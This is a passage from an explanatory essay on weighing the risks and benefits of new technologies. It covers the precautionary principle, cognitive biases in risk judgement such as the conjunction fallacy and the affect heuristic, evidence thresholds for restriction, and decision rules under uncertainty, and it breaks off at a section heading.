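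For example, a ban on research into dangerous viruses might prevent a laboratory accident that starts a pandemic, but it might also leave the world without a vaccine when a natural pandemic arrives. If the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough to require action, the principle would require society both to ban the research and to allow it. An exception for remedies that could themselves cause a catastrophe doesn't help. Nobody can show that a remedy could not possibly cause one, so the principle would never apply.

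Manson's objection is strongest when someone treats a loss as infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is infinite, so it makes no difference which catastrophe is more likely. With finite losses, the probabilities matter. Suppose the virus research has a 0.2% chance of causing a pandemic and reduces the chance of an equally bad natural one by 0.1 percentage points. Banning the research is then safer than allowing it, but would be more dangerous if the two numbers were swapped. The objection therefore defeats an argument that relies only on a catastrophe being possible, but not an argument that one catastrophe is more likely than the other.

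Some of Pascal's defenders reply that only traditional religions deserve consideration, which would rule out an invented god who rewards unbelievers. But a religion's age does not obviously make it more likely to be true. The corresponding rule for technology is to consider only catastrophes for which someone can describe a plausible mechanism. This rule is easier to justify, because a mechanism is some evidence that the catastrophe could happen. It would rule out polywater but keep both pandemics under consideration.

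### When unknown effects cancel out

In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two situations in which people cannot foresee the effects of their actions. She calls one of them simple cluelessness. For example, helping an elderly person across the road may hold up traffic for a few seconds. That could slightly change when some couples conceive, and so which children they have, and one of those children could become a dictator. But walking past could have the same result, and there is no reason to think it more likely in either case. Greaves thinks people can reasonably ignore such effects because the possibilities cancel out.

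In complex cluelessness, there are reasons to expect one option's unknown effects to be better than another's, reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's main example is a charity that provides bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives may affect population size and the economy for generations, and there are serious arguments both that these effects would be good and that they would be bad. Not knowing which arguments are stronger doesn't justify assuming that the possible good and bad effects cancel out.

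The virus research is probably a case of complex cluelessness, since few people could state its two probabilities with confidence. Suppose that a pandemic would kill 10 million people, and that the research could change its probability by anything from −0.1 to +0.1 percentage points. The expected effect is between 10,000 fewer deaths and 10,000 more. If the research were also certain to save 100 lives by improving diagnostic tests, that benefit would settle the matter if the effects on the risk of a pandemic cancelled out exactly, but not when those effects could be up to 100 times as large in either direction.

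Hansson's symmetry tests don't separate these two situations, because his phrase "not less plausible" means either that B′ is at least as plausible as B or that nobody can tell which is more plausible. He chose this wording to avoid reintroducing probabilities, but it allows an argument to fail a test even when the possible harm and the possible benefit are far from balanced. Betz calls the symmetry arguments "weak and preliminary", because they consider only some of the possible effects and a fuller analysis will replace them. Hansson himself called his tests a first beginning. The tests can show that someone has not yet made a case, but they can't show that a danger is negligible.

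One possibility can legitimately cancel another only when the evidence is symmetrical. The two outcomes should be about equally large, any reason for linking one of them to the technology should apply equally to the other, and someone should have looked for a difference. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism now meets these conditions. Researchers have compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no difference in autism, and nobody has found a plausible mechanism. It is still logically possible that the vaccine contributes to autism, but Hansson points out that it is just as possible that it protects against it.

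The two pandemics do not meet the conditions, because laboratory accidents and missing vaccines are dangers with separate causes. Anyone deciding on the virus research would have to study both dangers, perhaps starting with how often laboratories have had accidents and how often similar research has led to a vaccine.

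## How do vivid stories and prior attitudes distort the comparison?

The danger of a laboratory leak is hard to compare with the danger of not having a vaccine, even with good evidence about both, because the wording of a scenario affects how likely it seems. A detailed story about a leak can make one seem more probable, and readers who already dislike the research tend to see less benefit in it. Psychologists have studied these effects since the 1970s, mostly by giving students short questionnaires. Their experiments are good evidence that people make such errors, but weaker evidence of how large the errors are in real decisions about technology.

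### Detailed forecasts

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave a questionnaire to 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports average estimates of 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

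The two averages can't both be right. Every future that contains an invasion and a suspension also contains a suspension, so the two events together can be at most as probable as the suspension alone: P(A and B) ≤ P(B). In Tversky and Kahneman's terms, someone commits the conjunction fallacy when they compare the combination directly with the single event and still rank the combination as more probable.

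Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one of the statements, so nobody could have taken the short version to mean "suspension but no invasion", as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out. But this design also means that no forecaster contradicted himself. The group that saw the short version may not have thought of Poland, in which case their 0.14% was the worse estimate. A detailed scenario can remind readers of a real danger as well as mislead them, and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

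Other experiments did ask people to compare the statements directly. In the best known, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda who was outspoken and had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second was chosen by 85%. Some might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist. But when the question said "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of another group still rated the combination as more likely. Expertise did not help much either, since doctors made the same error about patients' symptoms 91% of the time.

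The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when the question is about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, explains. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. They asked students without statistical training to estimate how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. The share who gave the second group a higher figure depended on the wording:

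| Version of the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, with an estimate of the share over 55 first | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, with an estimate of the number over 55 first | 11% |

In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer, published joint experiments with a third psychologist, Barbara Mellers, as arbiter. Some of the frequency questions again produced the error, and the two sides still disagreed about why. Other researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times. The Istanbul result comes from one small sample, although Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern in students' forecasts of a flood. The two acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how common the fallacy is in everyday forecasting.

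### Five likely steps

Suppose that a company says its new battery will cut carbon emissions. For this to happen as planned, the battery must work outside the laboratory, factories must be able to mass-produce it, it must pass safety tests, carmakers must adopt it and drivers must buy the cars. Each step has an 80% chance if all the earlier ones have succeeded. The probability of the whole story is

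0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

so the plan will probably fail, even though each step is likely to succeed. Adding a sixth step with the same chance would make the story fuller and reduce its probability to 26%.

A reader who has learned this lesson can easily make the opposite mistake and dismiss an outcome because one story about it is improbable. The battery could cut emissions in another way, such as by storing solar power. If a technology could cause a serious accident in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A critic could show that each story is unlikely and still be wrong to call the technology safe.

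Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging probabilities by imagining scenarios favours outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. This bias often favours a new technology, because developers plan its benefits but not its accidents. But it can also hide benefits, since some uses are hard to imagine in advance. In 1960, for example, nobody could have written a convincing story for each of the laser's later uses.

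### Imagining an outcome and listing its causes

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner better chances than the other group did. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. This made the disease seem more likely when its symptoms were familiar and concrete, but less likely when they were vague and hard to picture.

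A motive can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the finding added that he did it "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% ranked it higher, although he could have killed the employee for many other reasons.

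In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that people judge the probability of descriptions of events, so a more detailed description of the same event can seem more probable. They asked Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who considered "natural causes" as a whole gave an average estimate of 58%. Others considered heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates of 22%, 18% and 33% added up to 73%. But Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing unusual examples could lower an estimate, probably because these drew attention away from the common ones.

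These results matter when a writer describes one side of a question in more detail than the other. An article that lists eight ways gene editing could go wrong, and adds only that it "may also have medical benefits", will probably make the harms seem more likely than if it had just mentioned "possible accidents". A company brochure can do the reverse, and neither writer has to say anything false.

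### Liking a technology and judging its risks

A person's attitude to a technology can distort their estimates of both its benefits and its harms. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity or technology tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, while people who disliked it did the opposite. Slovic and others later proposed that this happens because of the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people consult their overall feeling about something instead of weighing its risks and benefits separately.

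Another possible explanation for the 1994 result is that people asked about the risk of X-rays subtract the benefits and report what is left. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) therefore ran two experiments, reported in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In the first, 54 Australian students rated 23 items such as cars and pesticides, and about half of them had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. Finucane and colleagues expected hurried students to rely more on feeling. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 with the time limit and −0.33 without it. The difference was in the expected direction, but its statistical significance was borderline.

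The second experiment matters more here because it tested whether information about one side changes people's judgement of the other. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and rated the risks and benefits again. After a text on nuclear power's good safety record, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61. The average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text did not discuss benefits. When a text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

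Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, having registered their plans in advance. Three of the four predictions held:

| What the text described | Rating it did not discuss | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 |
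| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 (predicted to rise) |

There is therefore good evidence that one judgement affects the other for these technologies. The cause is less certain, because neither study showed that feelings produced the effect. Efendic and colleagues suggest that some people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

It is sometimes reasonable to infer a technology's benefits from its risks, or the reverse. A surgical robot that often misses its target is both dangerous and of little use. But you can't infer how much electricity a nuclear plant produces from information about radioactive waste. Finucane and colleagues think that riskier activities tend to have greater benefits, because people ban those that are very risky and nearly useless. This pattern is a weaker guide to new technologies, since nobody has yet had the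 chance to reject the bad ones.

Spillover distorts the comparison of benefits and harms because it counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a new treatment would save 60 lives a year and cause 50 deaths. Researchers then discover a side effect that raises the number of deaths to 55, so the treatment is still worth having. If the discovery also leads a committee to lower its estimate of the lives saved by a tenth, to 54, the committee will reject the treatment even though the evidence about its benefit hasn't changed. Good news about safety can cause the opposite error by making a weak benefit look larger.

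### The reversal test

People may also irrationally prefer an option because it preserves the status quo, which *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) calls status quo bias. The paper cites a survey of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had, and 5.8% preferred the reliable service at its higher price.

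This result could have other causes, since people with frequent power cuts may already have bought generators. Bostrom and Ord accept that single studies usually have alternative explanations, and rely on the pattern across many studies. In another experiment they cite, people decided how to invest an imaginary inheritance. They were much more likely to choose an investment if the money was already in it, even though switching cost almost nothing.

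The reversal test is meant to detect status quo bias in arguments about technology. It applies when someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad overall. If they think decreasing it would also be bad, they should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Someone who can't explain this may have status quo bias. A quantity can usually take many values and few of them are best, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

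Bostrom and Ord's example is a safe technology for raising human intelligence. Most opponents would also object to lowering it, so they need a reason to think that current intelligence is about right. Evolution doesn't give them one, because it selected for reproduction in a very different environment. The opponents could also point to disruption, such as having to rewrite school curricula, or to unknown risks. Bostrom and Ord reply that the disruption would be temporary while the benefits would last, and that the unknown effects could also be unexpectedly good, though good effects may be harder to picture than bad ones.

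Bostrom and Ord add a second test to address the costs of change. In their scenario, a poison in the water supply will slightly reduce everyone's intelligence, and people use gene therapy to cancel the effect. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this, although the change would require the same adjustments as ordinary enhancement. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the costs of adjusting are not a good enough reason to reject enhancement.

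The main objection is that preferring the status quo can be rational even when a better state is available. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues that people can have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist. Someone may reasonably want to keep an old town centre even if a new one would be slightly more beautiful, though they would not have wanted to build the old one if the new one had been there first. Their preference does not show that the present state is best, but it is not a mistake. This objection is strong for buildings, languages and ways of life, but weaker when the dispute is only about how many people a technology will save or kill.

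Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord suppose. One limit is that it needs a quantity that can go up or down. It works for the length of drug trials. A person who opposes both shorter and longer trials should be able to say why the present length is right, perhaps because regulators have adjusted it after past mistakes. The test is harder to apply to mitochondrial donation, which has no obvious opposite. It also can't detect a bias in favour of new things, which is at least as likely as status quo bias among a technology's developers.

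### Practices for commentators

The best-tested remedy is to ask for numbers of cases and to estimate the parts before the whole. This cut the error rate in the heart attack question from 65% to 11%. A commentator could ask in how many of 100 similar projects each step of a scenario would succeed. But Tversky and Kahneman tested the remedy on a health survey of real men who could be counted, and it may work less well for a technology with no close precedents.

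Estimating benefit and harm separately is sensible but not sufficient. Participants in both nuclear power experiments rated them separately, and information about one still shifted their rating of the other. A stronger method would be to have different people estimate each, or to write down the estimate of benefit before reading about the harms and change it only for a reason that concerns the benefit. Neither experiment tested these methods. The results from the Australian students suggest that taking more time may help a little, but that evidence is weak.

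Writers should also describe both sides in similar detail. Hansson's advice to look for possibilities on both sides will help less if one side gets three pages and the other a sentence. The experiments show that unequal detail can shift judgements, but not whether equal detail corrects them. Efendic and colleagues gave some participants information about both risks and benefits, but excluded that group because the design could not show how one judgement affected the other. Readers may also take equal detail to mean that the two outcomes are equally likely, so each scenario needs its own probability.

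The essay *Burdensome Details* recommends questioning each detail of a forecast separately, such as by asking someone who predicts that China will start an arms race how they know it will be China. The advice follows from the arithmetic, whether or not anyone has tested it as a habit. The commentator should then drop any unsupported details and estimate the probability that any country will start an arms race, which may be much higher than the probability of the original story.

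## How much evidence should be required before restricting a technology?

Once a government has estimated how likely a harm is, it still has to decide whether that likelihood justifies restricting the technology. The answer depends on what people would lose because of the restriction and how much harm it would prevent, so no single standard of evidence suits every case. Supporters of most of the well-known positions, from the precautionary principle to "permissionless innovation", disagree about how to count these losses and harms, or about what to do when nobody can estimate them.

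### A threshold for restricting

Suppose a technology has a probability p of causing a harm of size L, and a restriction would prevent a share e of that harm. The restriction has a direct cost K, such as the cost of inspections. It also gives up a share f of the technology's benefit B, which has a probability q of being real. On average, the restriction is worthwhile when the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs:

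p × e × L > K + q × f × B

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the lowest probability of harm that justifies the restriction:

p > (K + q × f × B) / (e × L)

Let L = 1,000, e = 0.5, K = 5, B = 100, q = 0.4 and f = 0.25, with harms, costs and benefits all in the same unit. The threshold is then

(5 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 100) / (0.5 × 1,000) = 15 / 500 = 3%

so a harm that will probably never happen can still justify the restriction. The next table changes one input at a time.

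| Change | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| The harm is ten times as large (L = 10,000) | 0.3% |
| The restriction prevents only a tenth of the harm (e = 0.1) | 15% |
| The benefit is certain (q = 1) | 6% |
| The benefit is certainly not real (q = 0) | 1% |

In this example, the size of the harm and the effectiveness of the restriction matter more than doubts about the benefit. If developers can avoid a restriction by moving abroad, the government needs much stronger evidence of harm to justify it.

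The threshold also depends on how strict the measure is. A ban that prevented all the harm and gave up all the benefit, at the same direct cost, would be better than doing nothing if p were above 4.5%. But it would be better than the milder restriction only if p were above 6%, because it would prevent another 500p of harm and give up another 30 of benefit. The best policy is therefore to do nothing if p is below 3%, use the milder restriction between 3% and 6%, and ban the technology above 6%. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) suggests a similar scale, on which weak evidence might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

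The formula treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 10. But Sunstein notes that most people would choose to lose $20 for certain over a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble's average loss is only $19.80. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that giving extra weight to bad outcomes in this way is a better basis for precaution than a dislike of unknown probabilities. A society that counted the harm as twice its actual size would halve the threshold to 1.5%.

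How much evidence a regulator needs to reach the threshold depends on how likely they thought the harm was beforehand. A regulator who initially puts the chance of harm at 0.1% needs evidence about 31 times as likely to appear if the harm is real as if it is not. One who starts at 1% needs evidence only about 3 times as likely. Two regulators who agree on the threshold can therefore disagree about whether the same study is enough.

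### Inductive risk

In philosophy of science, inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) pointed out that nobody can completely verify a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this judgement depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we should require stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

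The threshold formula gives the same result. In the example, a false alarm results in a loss of 15. A missed harm results in a loss of 485, which is the 500 that the restriction would have prevented minus the 15 saved by not restricting. The threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses, or 15 / (15 + 485) = 3%. If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be 50%. Conventional significance levels, such as 5%, don't reflect these losses, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's view that there is "nothing sacred" about such levels.

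One objection is that scientists can report a probability and let the government decide what to do. Rudner replied that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is the right one. Jeffrey (1956) argued instead that scientists neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Rudner's reply doesn't show that scientists have to judge the consequences for society, since they could report several probabilities under different assumptions. But *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) gives a better reason to doubt that scientists can leave such judgements to others: scientists make many choices before they have any probability to report.

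Her example is a 1978 study in which Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The third time, in 1990, seven pathologists working at the paper industry's request disagreed about how to classify the growths and decided by majority vote. The state of Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules.

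A pathologist who calls every borderline growth cancer is less likely to miss a harm but more likely to raise a false alarm. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally help prevent biased judgments, but at the two higher doses the pathologists could see other liver damage on the slides, which could reveal that a rat had been dosed. A larger study would make both errors less likely. With only 50 female rats at each dose, the researchers could not have detected a one-percentage-point rise in the cancer rate, but even a study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

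Douglas is right that someone has to decide how to treat the borderline growths, but pathologists could leave that decision to others by publishing one count that includes those growths and another that leaves them out. This would also help to avoid allowing for the severity of a missed harm twice. Suppose an even-handed reading of the slides puts p at 2% and a deliberately cautious one puts it at 4%. The 3% threshold is already low because the harm would be large. A government that compared the cautious figure with this threshold would restrict the technology only because the pathologists and the people who set the threshold had both allowed for the same danger.

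### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty is not a sufficient reason to leave a serious threat unaddressed. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments should not delay cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage merely because scientists are not yet sure.

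About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further in 1998 with the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement*, issued after a meeting in Wisconsin. The *Wingspread Statement* calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment, without requiring that the damage be serious or the measures cost-effective. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity and requires an open process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

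A government that restricts a technology because of a 3% chance of harm is following the Rio version of the precautionary principle, since it has not waited for certainty. Critics call this version trivial because no reasonable person demands certainty. Sunstein considers it a truism but thinks it can still be useful. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that society should take no costly steps against global warming until it was sure the problem was real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds that opponents of regulation have often relied on the lack of conclusive proof even when there was some evidence of harm, as with asbestos.

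Between the weakest and strongest versions there are several others. Sunstein cites four that the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished:

- Uncertainty should not prevent a government from regulating an activity that may cause substantial harm.
- Regulators should add a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
- Developers must use the best available safety technology unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk.
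- Governments should prohibit the activity unless its supporters can show that there is no appreciable risk.

The best-available-technology and prohibitory versions of the precautionary principle both require developers to show that their product poses no appreciable risk. A developer who can't show this must use the best available technology to reduce the risk under the first version, but must abandon the product under the second.

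### Does the principle forbid every option?

Sunstein mainly objects to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence or high the cost. He argues that these versions give no guidance because regulation creates risks too. The philosopher Neil Manson had made a similar objection about catastrophes, and Sunstein applies it to ordinary risks.

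In 2001 the US government considered lowering the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. This would cost over $200 million a year and might save between 5 and 112 lives a year, so each life saved would cost at least $40 million on the lower estimate and $1.8 million on the higher one. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the expense could close some water companies, leaving people to dig private wells with even more arsenic. The strong precautionary principle would forbid both the old limit and the new one, because arsenic might kill people under either. Similarly, it would forbid both nuclear power and a ban on nuclear power that led to burning more coal.

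Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this problem because they look at one risk at a time, dislike losses more than they value gains, and assume nature is benign.

Defenders reply that Sunstein has chosen an extreme version of the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the possible harms of acting and not acting are seldom equal. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel says a better answer is needed. Requiring a minimum amount of evidence of danger, for instance, does not help if there is also that much evidence that the precaution itself is dangerous.

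Steel's version of the precautionary principle has three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be, and what precaution should follow. His proportionality requirement, which limits how these parts may be combined, has two elements. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. He adds that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat, so governments should avoid decision rules that prevent them from acting until the science is settled.

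Research on dangerous viruses shows how this works. A rule might say that society should avoid anything that could plausibly lead to a pandemic. The research could lead to one through a leak, and a ban could lead to one by preventing the development of a vaccine, so the rule counts against both. Steel would then require just enough additional evidence to remove the contradiction. If laboratories had leaked viruses before, but no vaccine was known to have come from such research, a rule requiring a documented precedent would count against the research but not the ban. If stricter containment would also meet the safety target at lower cost, efficiency would favour it over a ban.

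Steel uses climate change as a real example. He argues that it could be catastrophic, while an effective carbon tax would be costly but not catastrophic, reducing world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. A rule against risking catastrophes can therefore support the tax without also forbidding it.

In his review of Steel's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Manson objects that Steel never defines "catastrophe" or explains how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. He also thinks Steel counts the same harm two or three times, because precaution influences how scientists judge the evidence, what general approach the government takes and which rule regulators apply. Cautious readings of the dioxin slides could cause the same problem.

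Consistency answers Sunstein's charge that the precautionary principle forbids every option. But when the evidence for two dangers is equally good, there may be no consistent rule that supports either course, and then the principle does not settle which one to take.

### Choosing without probabilities

If people can't agree on even a rough range for p, the threshold formula is little help. Decision theorists have proposed rules that need only a list of possible outcomes. The table shows the net benefit of three policies in three possible futures.

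| Policy | Large benefit, no harm | Moderate benefit, minor harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | 30 | −80 |
| Restrict | 60 | 20 | −30 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Maximin** chooses the policy with the best worst case. The worst cases are −80, −30 and 0, so it chooses the ban.

**Minimax regret** measures how far each result falls short of the best that any policy could have achieved in the same future. The largest shortfall is 80 for allowing the technology, 40 for restricting it and 100 for banning it, so restriction is the best policy under this rule.

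Analysts use **robust decision making** to find a policy that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures. If "acceptable" means a net benefit of at least 25, allowing the technology succeeds in two of the three futures, restricting it in one and banning it in none. If "acceptable" means losing no more than 40, restricting or banning it succeeds in all three, while allowing it fails in one.

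In practice, analysts use computer models to test policies in a very large number of futures, find where each policy fails, and try to improve it. In this example, allowing the technology fails only when there is serious harm, so they might add monitoring and a power to recall the product. If the results were then 90, 25 and −20, the new policy would pass the first test in two futures and the second in all three. It would also have the smallest maximum regret, at 20, although the ban would still be the best option under maximin.

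Maximin would require the ban even if the possible benefit were a million, because it depends only on the worst case. Hansson nevertheless defends it as the right form of the precautionary principle, arguing that taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcomes. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Minimax regret requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, while maximin requires only a ranking.

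In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, only under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Reliable probabilities must be unavailable. The people deciding must care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The rejected options must have unacceptable possible outcomes. The threats must be realistic. A ban on a new food colouring that might cause widespread poisoning could meet these conditions, since nobody needs another colouring. A ban on a promising cancer drug would fail the second condition, because patients would care a great deal about the lost benefit.

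Steel objects that these conditions hold only in easy cases, where other rules lead to the same choice. If the benefits in the table were close to zero, for example, minimax regret would also lead to a ban. Gardiner's rule is therefore little help with technologies that might bring both great benefits and great harms.

### Trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that society becomes safer mainly by taking risks and learning from mistakes. People learn from small accidents how to prevent larger ones. He contrasted this with "trial without error", which forbids a new technology until someone has solved the problems it might cause. People discover many of those problems only by using the technology, so a ban on trials also prevents them from learning how to make it safer.

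Wildavsky also thought that wealth protects people, because it pays for better food, safer homes and medical care. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World*, a sympathetic summary, he therefore wanted every safety regulation to save more people than it kills. For instance, if every £50 million of regulatory costs led indirectly to one death, a rule costing £500 million would have to save more than ten people. In the threshold formula, these indirect deaths belong in K.

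Airbags support Wildavsky's case for trial and error, because engineers studied real accidents and reduced the injuries that airbags caused. Asbestos counts against it, since the diseases appeared decades after exposure. Trial and error works best when mistakes are small and quickly noticed. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance.

The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens propose relying more on resilience, meaning the ability to limit the damage after something goes wrong, because realistic risks from emerging technologies are hard to predict. An essay from AEI, a US think tank, applies Wildavsky's argument to AI and calls open-source AI a cornerstone of safety. Releasing a model openly lets many people find its flaws. But the developer can't recall it, so a serious mistake would be hardest to correct in this kind of release.

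### Permission by default

Adam Thierer, a US policy analyst, similarly places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he defines permissionless innovation as the idea that governments should generally allow experiments with new technologies and business models. Under this idea, people should be free to continue with an invention, and deal with any problems later, unless someone makes a compelling case that it will bring serious harm.

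There are good reasons to allow new technologies by default. Many benefits can't be foreseen, as with the laser, so an inventor who had to justify a product in advance would leave them out. Established companies may also use safety rules to keep competitors out. And developers can't collect data on a technology's use until they deploy it.

In his Mercatus Center book *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer contrasts his view with the precautionary principle, which he describes as restricting innovations until developers prove that they will cause no harm, even to traditions or cultural norms. That version of the principle is much stricter than the Rio Declaration's. Thierer and a supporter of the Rio Declaration could agree about many technologies, because he also allows precautions in some cases.

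According to Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer would accept precautions if regulators could show that a development might have "irreversible, immediate, and catastrophic consequences". Reason's example is drones flying just above airport runways. This exception is too narrow if a harm has to meet all three conditions. Asbestos and the gases that damaged the ozone layer caused grave harm, but not immediately. The general rule, which requires a compelling case that an invention *will* cause serious harm, is also hard to reconcile with the threshold formula, under which a 3% chance can be enough.

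### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. If nobody can show whether p is above or below the threshold, the Wingspread version favours precautions and Thierer's favours letting the technology go ahead. Supporters of the Wingspread version don't have to demand absolute proof of safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they can ask developers to show that a product meets an agreed safety standard, though they still have to specify the standard.

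The burden of proof also affects how much evidence there will be. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri points out that a company may avoid investigating its product if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. She suggests sharing the burden, so that opponents would have to offer some evidence that the product might cause serious or irreversible harm, and developers would have to supply certain information before selling it. This seems sensible, because developers usually have the best access to the product and its test results, and critics who needed no evidence could block any product.

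Most of these positions say more about evidence of harm than about evidence of benefit:

| Position | Who has to show what | Does it test claimed benefits? |
|---|---|---|
| Rio | Supporters of a measure must show a serious threat and a cost-effective response | Only when estimating what the measure would cost |
| Wingspread | Developers must show that the activity is safe enough | Partly, by comparing it with the alternatives |
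| Sunstein | Regulators must consider the risks of every option | Yes, because losing a benefit can cost lives |
| Steel | Supporters of a precaution must apply the same standard to its own dangers | Only if losing the benefit would be a comparable harm |
| Gardiner | Supporters of a precaution must show that the catastrophe is realistic | Yes, by asking whether people care much about the gains |
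| Wildavsky | Supporters of a regulation must show that it saves more lives than it costs | Mostly through use |
| Thierer | Opponents must make a compelling case that there will be serious harm | No, users find out for themselves |

It is reasonable to let people sell a harmless product without proving that it is useful. But when a developer argues that a restriction would deprive society of benefits, those benefits need evidence too. US law has required drug companies to provide such evidence since 1962. In the original example, if the developer's evidence were so weak that the chance of a real benefit was 10% instead of 40%, the threshold for restricting the technology would fall from 3% to 1.5%.

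## When is it better to wait, to test or to go ahead?

The threshold formula for restricting a technology assumes that a government decides once, using today's evidence. Often the government could instead wait until it knows more, or test the technology on a small scale first. Waiting makes sense when a mistake would be permanent and better evidence will arrive anyway. It achieves little if people can learn about the harm only by using the technology. Economists have applied this reasoning to choices as large as whether to risk human extinction for faster growth or longer lives.

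### Option value

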